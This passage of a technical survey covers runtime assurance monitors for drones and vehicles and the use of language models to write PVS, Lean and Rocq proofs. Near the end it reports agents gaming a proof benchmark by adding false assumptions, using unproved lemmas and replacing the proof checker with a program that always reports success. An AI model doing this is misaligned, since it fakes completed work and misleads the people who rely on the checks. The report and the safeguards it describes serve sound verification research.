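The formula for the handover point needs correcting before anyone reuses the example. The paper and the conference slides both give (√(AL) − τ)² / 2, which subtracts a time from a speed. It is correct when A is 1, but for this vehicle it gives 190 metres, far beyond the wall. PVS could hardly have proved the system safe with that value, so the error is probably in the write-up.

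The switch condition in the paper also limits the speed to √(AL), which is 20 metres per second here. That limit would be too high on its own. A vehicle at 40.5 metres and travelling at 20 metres per second would pass the check, reach 51 metres at 22 metres per second, and stop at 111.5 metres. A vehicle that starts from rest cannot get into that state because v² ≤ 8s, but the proof has to include this inequality as well as the switch condition. Lowering the speed limit in the switch condition to 18 metres per second would make the inequality unnecessary.

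### Three cases with drones

*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (Slagel, White and colleagues, 2024) applies the rule to three situations in which an unknown controller flies a drone.

In one example, a drone follows another and must keep a minimum distance behind it. Both fly between a known minimum and maximum speed, and the fallback is for the follower to slow to the minimum. Suppose these speeds are 10 and 16 metres per second, the follower can slow down at 2 metres per second squared, the monitor checks once a second, and the minimum distance is 30 metres. In the worst case, the follower flies at 16 metres per second and the leader at 10. The gap shrinks by 6 metres before the next check and by another 9 metres during the 3 seconds of braking. The monitor must therefore step in unless the gap is more than 45 metres.

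The paper's formula gives 38 metres, and a gap of that size could shrink to 23 metres. As printed, the formula also requires a smaller gap when checks are less frequent, which cannot be right. Slagel and colleagues report that the proof revealed an upper limit on the time between checks, which would be 3 seconds here. This limit may come from the formula, because its allowance for braking becomes negative beyond 3 seconds. With the distance calculated above, a larger gap could make up for slower checks.

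In another case, a drone meets an intruder head-on, perhaps while delivering a package between tall buildings. The fallback is to accelerate sideways while flying on at the same forward speed. If the drones must stay 32 metres apart and the sideways acceleration is 4 metres per second squared, moving far enough takes 4 seconds. If each flies at up to 20 metres per second, they approach each other at up to 40. With checks every half second, the manoeuvre must begin while they are still

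32 + 40 × (0.5 + 4) = 212 metres

apart. Slagel and colleagues require the time between checks to be less than the 4 seconds that the sideways movement takes. The model assumes that the intruder never moves sideways itself. If both drones dodged towards the same side of the street, the gap between them might never open.

The remaining case concerns a fixed-wing aircraft that must stay inside a circular airspace. The unknown controller may fly it anywhere in an inner circle. If the aircraft leaves that circle, the fallback turns it anticlockwise until it faces the centre, then flies it straight there. Around the inner circle is a warning ring, which must be wide enough for two things:

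- The aircraft may fly outwards for up to τ seconds before the monitor notices.
- The turn itself may take it further out. If the aircraft is flying clockwise along the boundary, an anticlockwise turn carries it outwards by a full turning diameter.

The aircraft can fly at up to 20 metres per second along each of the map's two axes, so its top speed is about 28 metres per second. At a turn rate of 0.2 radians per second, its turning diameter is about 283 metres. Half a second of delay adds 14 metres, so the ring must be about 297 metres wide. The inner circle also needs a radius of more than 400 metres, because otherwise the aircraft could circle the centre without ever facing it.

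### Returning control

A drone that has avoided an intruder should resume its task, but the original rule does not determine how long the reversionary controller keeps control. Slagel and colleagues therefore proved a version in which a monitor also checks the reversionary controller, using a condition N. When N fails, control can return to the advanced controller. This version adds a fourth obligation, that M is true whenever N is false, so that the monitor never has to take control away again immediately after returning it. In the head-on case, N fails once the drone is more than 32 metres past the intruder.

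Slagel and colleagues also proved a rule for showing that the system can recover after M has failed. The rule shows that recovery happens in at least one run, but doesn't show that it happens in every run. Guaranteeing recovery within a certain time requires reasoning about the whole course of a run, which they plan to do with an extension of Plaidypvs.

These proofs are all about models, and Slagel and colleagues say they do not address the many difficulties of using runtime assurance in an industrial system. There appears to be no published account of an aircraft flying with a monitor verified in Plaidypvs. NASA has flown runtime assurance in separate work. Ancel et al. (2024) describe tests of drones for use over cities, in which software independent of the unassured autopilot assessed risks during flight. If necessary, contingency actions could then be taken automatically or by a pilot.

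### A network that steers on the ground

The best-documented demonstration with a neural network comes from Collins Aerospace, which built the system on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform with funding from DARPA, the US military research agency. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a network that uses camera images to estimate an aircraft's position relative to the centreline of a runway or taxiway. The aircraft steers using this estimate.

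Nobody can specify what the network should do with an image, so the monitors ignore the image network's answer and work out the aircraft's position in other ways:

- One adds up speeds from satellite navigation.
- One finds the painted line with conventional image processing, and can correct the satellite-based position.
- One adds up accelerations from inertial sensors, and takes over if neither of the others is available.

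The system uses whichever estimate has the smallest likely error. A contingency manager commands the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt, depending on where it is and where it would come to rest. The slow command exists because a stationary aircraft on a runway is a hazard. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate.

As a test, the team deliberately trained the network badly. One version was trained only on morning images and then had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both cases. The team generated the monitor-selection software and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness, and checked the overall design with a tool called AGREE, all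 without using PVS.

This is good evidence that the design can cope with a bad network, since the faults resulted from training rather than being invented error values. But a few demonstrations cannot show how often the monitors would fail, and the team chose the faults.

Collins later applied the idea to avoiding collisions in flight. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a system in which a network and a conventional planner each proposed a route, and the monitor predicted where both would lead before choosing one. The tests again included an intentionally defective network. Collins also used the verifier Marabou to analyse a network for this task. The network always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but not from an oncoming one at the minimum distance. Runtime assurance can contain a fault like this even if nobody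 has found it.

### ASTM F3269

ASTM International first published a standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft in 2017. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) is the second edition, F3269-21. The Japanese Standards Association still lists that edition in ASTM's 2026 volume.

The standard calls the untrusted part a complex function, which can be anything that has not gone through the usual design assurance. Four trusted parts surround it: an input manager that checks the data, a safety monitor, a switch, and one or more recovery functions. An important requirement is to work out the system's coverage, meaning the conditions in which at least one monitor and at least one recovery function both work. If the monitor works only above 50 metres and the recovery function only above 15 metres per second, the aircraft may use the complex function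 only when it meets both conditions.

Designers must also measure every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. The braking example shows why. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond while the vehicle keeps accelerating, the total delay is 0.8 seconds, and the handover point moves from 40.5 metres to

(20 − 3.2)² / 8 = 35.3 metres.

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues helped write the second edition of the standard and explain the reasoning behind it in *ASTM F3269*. The monitor and recovery function must meet the assurance level that the complex function would otherwise have needed, so if a failure of the network could be catastrophic, they must meet level A. Runtime assurance therefore moves the most demanding work to simpler software, which methods like those in the earlier sections can handle. Developers can then update the network without repeating most of that work.

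ASTM also warns designers not to use runtime assurance as a substitute for a well-designed complex function. This advice is sensible because the theorem would hold even if the network were so poor that the fallback had to do all the flying.

### What the proof takes for granted

These proofs assume nothing about what the network does, but they rely on assumptions about how the vehicle moves. If the road is wet, the brakes in the example might slow the vehicle at only 3 metres per second squared instead of 4. Braking from 20 metres per second at the 50-metre point, the vehicle would then need another 66.7 metres and stop nearly 17 metres too far. An engineer who knew about the wet road could move the handover point to about 34 metres. The airspace case has a similar gap because its equations for the turn leave out wind. A full circle takes about 31 seconds, and a wind of 5 metres per second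 would carry the aircraft 157 metres in that time, more than half the width of the warning ring.

The sensors must also be reliable. If the measured position could be 3 metres short of the true one, the vehicle would have to hand over control at a reading of 37.5 metres. A proof can easily account for this error if its maximum is known, and that maximum is much easier to measure than the behaviour of a network. But a sensor that fails without warning can cause both the monitor and the fallback to fail, so the ASTM standard requires checks on the data before either of them uses it.

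A safe fallback also has to exist. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot. Hobbs and colleagues suggest alternatives such as flying an aeroplane in circles or keeping a spacecraft in a safe orbit, though the aeroplane will eventually run out of fuel. Cofer asks whether designers can always find monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the network. They clearly can for braking, but in a crowded junction stopping may be as dangerous as continuing, and deciding which is safer could take as much judgement as driving.

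Where a suitable fallback exists, runtime assurance requires much less of the network than VerSAILLE does, because it enforces safe actions during operation instead of proving in advance that the network will produce them. However, a network with many faults may keep triggering the fallback.

Frequent switching between the network and the fallback can cause problems. If the network keeps steering an aircraft out of its airspace, the fallback could keep bringing it back until the battery is empty, and the flight would be safe but achieve nothing. Rapid switching can also wear out equipment and make passengers uncomfortable. One remedy is for the fallback to return control only when the system is well inside the safe region, some distance from where the fallback took over. Another is to adjust the network's commands gradually as danger approaches, instead of replacing them all at once. Hobbs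 and colleagues describe mathematical methods that find the smallest adjustment needed, but these require more computation during operation.

### When the monitor depends on a network

The most serious difficulty arises when the monitor itself needs a learned component to check whether the system is safe. The vehicle's monitor needs only a position and a speed, which conventional sensors can supply. But a monitor for avoiding pedestrians must locate them, and the best way to do that in an image is usually another neural network.

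The Collins taxiing system avoids this because satellite navigation, conventional image processing and inertial sensors can all estimate the aircraft's position. The alternatives still have to be good enough. If satellite navigation fails and snow hides the painted line, only the inertial sensors remain. A constant error of 0.05 metres per second squared in the measured acceleration causes a position error of 2.5 metres after 10 seconds and 10 metres after 20, so the aircraft would soon have to stop.

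When a system has no other way to perceive its surroundings, researchers try to detect when the network is likely to be wrong. The Collins system includes a monitor that checks whether an image resembles the training data, which helps determine when the aircraft can resume moving after slowing or stopping. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, combines both methods for a similar camera network. The conditions that Păsăreanu and colleagues derive for a network's outputs can also be used to detect likely errors.

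Monitors that estimate a network's reliability from data can reduce dangerous errors, but they cannot provide the guarantee that the NASA rule requires. Suppose a network makes a serious error on one image in a thousand and the monitor misses 1% of these errors. One image in 100,000 then leads to an undetected error, which at ten images a second is one every 2.8 hours. The true rate could be higher, because low sun or fresh snow may cause the network and its monitor to fail at the same time.

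## How much work does a PVS proof take, and can language models do it?

A runtime monitor, a certificate checker for neural networks or a PVS export for Vehicle would each need new PVS proofs, and few people know how to write them. Language models have recently written very large proofs in other provers. Published work on machine learning for PVS is more modest and is mostly about suggesting the next step of a proof.

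### Learning PVS and keeping proofs working

Masci and Muñoz report that becoming fluent in PVS usually takes several weeks. They attribute much of the difficulty to Emacs, the text editor traditionally used as the PVS interface. Emacs shows specifications, running proofs and file lists in windows that look alike to a beginner, and its PVS version has over 100 typed commands.

Their alternative, VSCode-PVS, underlines errors as the user types and shows a symbol's definition when the user points at it. A button above each theorem starts a proof, and a tree shows the proof's branches. Users can run several proofs at once, which the Emacs interface doesn't allow. Proof Mate, which Masci and Dutle added later, suggests commands for the current goal. These features make PVS easier to use, but the user still has to find the idea behind a proof.

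The time a proof takes depends heavily on how much the user can reuse. Miner and Leathrum needed less than three hours for each new division table because they were adapting an existing proof. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, in Isabelle was at the other extreme. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, estimate that the original work took about 20 person-years and produced over 100,000 lines of proof for 10,000 lines of C.

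Finished proofs also need maintenance, because many saved commands refer to formulas by number. Suppose a saved proof contains `(inst -2 "5")`, which applies the second assumption to the number 5. If a new version of PVS simplifies the first assumption away, the second is renumbered −1 and the command no longer works. A changed definition in NASALib can have the same effect. PVS rejects the broken proof, so this is safe, but someone has to repair it. SRI's tests on NASALib are less helpful for proofs that users keep private.

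PVS has fewer users than Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, so a newcomer has fewer people to ask and fewer examples to copy. Lean's main library contains more than 200,000 theorems, several times as many as NASALib. A large group of volunteers maintains Lean's library, while PVS and NASALib depend mainly on SRI and NASA.

### Predicting the next command

In *CoProver*, Yeh, Hitaj and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model to help PVS users choose which command to try next and which library lemma to use. Their program first turns the sequent into a list of symbols. It keeps whole numbers and function names, drops the brackets, and replaces the names of variables and constants with a placeholder. It also marks which formulas are assumptions and which are conclusions, and puts the user's last three commands at the front.

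The placeholders let the model learn from proofs that use different names. They also make x < y and y < x look identical, but this should rarely affect the choice of command, since the same command often works for both.

The proofs in NASALib contained 184,335 steps. Yeh and colleagues trained the model on about 18,000 of them and tested it on 2,000 others. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the command in the finished proof:

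| Information given to the model | CoProver | Best simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Sequent and last three commands | 48% | 30% |
| Sequent only | 28% | 22% |
| Last three commands only | 21% | 30% |

One of the simpler methods reached 37% when it also had some information about symbol order. CoProver's first seven suggestions included the correct command more than 70% of the time.

A list like that could help a beginner, but writing proofs is much harder. If only the expert's command worked at each step, a 48% chance per command would give about one chance in 1,500 of completing a ten-command proof. This estimate ignores that several commands often work, which raises the chance, and that a command's name may not be enough, which lowers it. For example, `inst` needs a value and `case` needs a statement, and Yeh and colleagues left predicting these to future work.

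For the second task, the model turns the goal and each lemma into lists of numbers and ranks the lemmas by how similar their lists are to the goal's. Yeh and colleagues trained it on lemmas people had chosen in earlier proofs, with 9,468 candidates. They report that CoProver outperformed earlier methods on both tasks. Lemma search may be the more useful of the two, because even an expert can't remember thousands of lemmas, and the right one may be in a theory the user has never opened.

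Another SRI project from 2023, math-PVS by Saidi, Jha and Sahai, proposed using a language model to translate theorems from research papers into PVS, which could then help check the papers. It described how this might work but did not establish how often it would succeed.

*PVSGym* (Acharya, Nukala and Shankar, 2025) describes an environment for reinforcement learning. A program chooses a command, PVS carries it out and returns the remaining goals, and the program gradually learns which choices lead to finished proofs. The environment includes a dataset of expert work from NASALib. The researchers planned to make the environment and dataset public. Their abstract gives no success rates.

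### Larger proofs in other provers

He and colleagues took a similar step-by-step approach to seL4 but combined it with a search. They trained a fairly small language model on existing seL4 proofs. In each round, the model suggests 128 next steps for each of up to five goals, and Isabelle tries them all. The system discards any new goal that has a counterexample and continues with the most promising ones. If the search fails, it calls Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that looks for useful lemmas and passes the problem to automatic provers.

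The system proved 77.6% of the theorems in the test, compared with 40.3% for Sledgehammer alone. But many seL4 proofs are only a line or two long. The theorems it proved account for 36.2% of the lines of proof that people had written, and it proved only about 20% of the theorems whose original proofs were longer than ten lines. People had also already stated every theorem, including the intermediate ones, and finding the right intermediate theorems is a large part of the work.

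*TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on proofs in TLA+, a language for describing systems in which many processes run at once. An AI agent receives a description of a system and a property to prove, and has to find the intermediate claims itself. The best language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 31 of 70 properties.

One property was that a group of servers never has two leaders in the same term. The agent could not prove this directly, so it proved the stronger claim that every leader has votes from a majority and each server votes for at most one candidate per term. Any two majorities share a server, so if a term had two leaders, that server would have voted twice. Shankar had to supply this kind of step by hand for the two processes sharing a resource.

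People can design the method for a proof while an agent helps write it. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small teaching operating system kernel, in 102 days. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and the Rocq proof has about 1.6 million, or 240 per line of code. The seL4 proof has about ten per line of code, but the xv6 proof goes down to the compiled instructions. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, helped write the proofs and the intermediate specifications. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the overall method, worked closely on the specifications, and gave the agents instructions about three times as long as the paper.

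They found 11 bugs in xv6, including some that would crash it. These bugs are better evidence of the proof's value than the proof's length is. They also describe the limits of their main theorem. For example, it states that if someone types `echo hello world`, any output will be `hello world` or one of a few listed errors. A kernel that printed nothing would also satisfy the theorem, so someone still has to run the system to see that it responds.

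There is less evidence about how much time the agents save. Slides from Lean (2026) describe how Ilya Sergey verified a safety checker for Move, a programming language for digital contracts, in 27 working days with Claude's help. The estimate without AI was five to six months, but nobody did the work without AI to check it. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but a person still had to devise new proof strategies.

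Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest project. Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, and the proofs came to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). The libraries were already part of Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which tests programs on huge numbers of generated inputs to find bugs. Anthropic's system automatically turned these tests into specifications (OpenNET, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026), and the work exposed hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed.

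People had little to specify, because the main requirement was that the program not crash. An image library that returned a blank picture for every file could meet this requirement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, on a model of the processor and operating system. OpenNET also mentions a more demanding proof, that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard.

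### What would carry over to PVS

A small community produces fewer examples for a model to learn from, but NASALib seems to have enough proof steps to try the method that He and colleagues used. They trained their model on 181,887 steps, slightly fewer than Yeh and colleagues found in NASALib. The NASALib steps may be less useful, because they range from trigonometry to fault-tolerant protocols, while the seL4 proofs concern one kernel. PVS would also need a substitute for Sledgehammer's search for lemmas, and CoProver's lemma retrieval is a start.

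General-purpose models have a different problem, which is that they were trained on far more Lean and Rocq than PVS. When He and colleagues gave a seL4 theorem to Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, two leading models from 2025, both failed, misusing seL4's specialised commands and citing lemmas that do not exist. In the xv6 proof, newer agents worked in a framework that Kaashoek and Zeldovich were still developing, which suggests that these agents cope better with unfamiliar material. But that framework was built on Rocq, which the agents could already use. An agent working in PVS would have to learn much of the language from old manuals and its own mistakes.

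Those mistakes do little damage, because the prover rejects a proof that doesn't work, so nobody has to find the failures by reading. Tahat's *Metrics for Large Language Model-Generated Proofs in a High-Assurance Application Domain* describes an early example from Collins Aerospace, which used GPT-4 to recreate existing Coq proofs about a security system. More than 60% of the proofs worked on the first attempt, and 97% worked within three.

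PVS can also reveal mistakes before any proof begins. If an agent wrote the first version of `tau`, the false TCC would expose the error. Lean would accept the definition because it allows division by zero.

However, an agent can remove a false TCC in the wrong way. It could restrict the range rate to numbers that are both positive and negative. No such numbers exist, so the TCC would become true, but `tau` would be useless. PVS would reveal the problem only when someone tried to apply `tau` to an actual range rate.

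Repairing old proofs after an update is probably the safest first use of language models in PVS. People have already reviewed the theorem statements, so the model can leave them unchanged and only has to find new proof commands.

### A proved theorem about a faulty warning

New theorems are riskier. Suppose an agent uses the corrected `tau`, which accepts only negative range rates, to write a collision warning and a theorem about it:

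```
warn(r: nonneg_real, v: closing): bool = tau(r, v) >= 20

warns_in_time: THEOREM
  FORALL (r: nonneg_real, v: closing):
    r <= 1000 AND v >= 50 IMPLIES warn(r, v)
```

The theorem should state that the system gives a warning whenever another aircraft is within 1,000 metres and closing at 50 metres per second or more. `v` is negative for closing aircraft, so the second condition should be `v <= -50`. The theorem instead requires `v` to be both below zero and at least 50, which is impossible. The theorem is therefore true whatever `warn` does, and PVS would accept a proof of it.

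The warning condition is reversed, so the warning sounds when the estimated time is 20 seconds or more and does not sound when only 5 seconds remain. This produces no false TCC, because every expression has the right type. With the correct condition, the proof would fail, for example for an aircraft 250 metres away and closing at 50 metres per second.

One safeguard is to prove that a theorem's conditions can all be met at once. Here, no range and range rate meet both conditions, so attempting that proof would expose the mistake.

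Language models make errors of this kind. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, cite a program that had to translate into Lean the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct answer is 45). The program declared x a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim became provable. They also cite an agent whose translations of graduate-level mathematics passed Lean's checks 89.5% of the time but were faithful only 60.5% of the time. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in expert review, but the 3ˣ example is easy to check.

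A specification can also be too weak even when the situation it covers can occur. In *Function Contracts and Beyond*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a function that adds an item to a list. One specification requires only that the result be some list, so a function that emptied the list would also meet it. Showing that the situation can occur wouldn't reveal this weakness, so someone has to notice that the specification requires too little.

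Li and colleagues used language models to write specifications and proofs for 259 C functions, then had people review whether the specifications matched the requirements. They estimate that the review took between ten minutes and eight hours for each of seven cases. In one cryptographic module, the generated specification restricted the order in which a program could call the functions. Reviewing that restriction revealed code that could read outside its permitted memory, which the developers have since fixed.

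As proofs get easier to produce, this kind of review becomes the limiting step. In mathematics it can be quick. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude took 11 days to write 13 million lines of Lean, but the theorem fits on one line and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for centuries. The requirements for an aircraft system can fill hundreds of pages, and nobody can write the main requirement for a network that interprets camera images.

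### Do cheap proofs expose more prover bugs?

There is little direct evidence, but an automatic search gives soundness bugs many more chances to appear than a person typing commands does. The system from He and colleagues can try 640 steps in a round. If one proof step in a million triggered a soundness bug, a person who typed 200 commands every day would trigger it about once in 14 years, and the search would trigger it after about 1,600 rounds.

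Accepting an invalid proof of a true theorem does little harm. But a proof of a false theorem can succeed only through a bug in the prover, so running a proof search long enough on false theorems amounts to searching for such bugs.

Agents can also get around a prover that has no bugs. Cheng and colleagues caught one agent adding a false assumption, another relying on a lemma it had not proved, and a third replacing the proof checker with a short program that always reported success. Their system now keeps the specification read-only, forbids new assumptions, checks that every lemma has a proof, and runs the final check on a fresh copy of the tools.

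PVS marks a theorem as incomplete if it depends on an unproved lemma, but it accepts new axioms and answers from oracles such as MetiTarski. Anyone who lets an agent write PVS proofs should forbid both and check the finished files on a separate machine.

Most errors found so far are outside the provers. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found one bug in the official model of the RISC-V processor and another in the tool that translates that model into Lean. This fits Paulson's view that soundness bugs are not usually what spoils a project.

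When proofs take little work, it also becomes practical to prove the same theorem in two provers, which are unlikely to share a bug. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have already moved their whole development from Rocq to Lean. A second proof could be especially useful for PVS, whose saved proofs leave out too much for another program to check. An agent could look for a new proof in Lean without the missing details. A person would still have to confirm that the Lean version means the same as the original, starting with every division.
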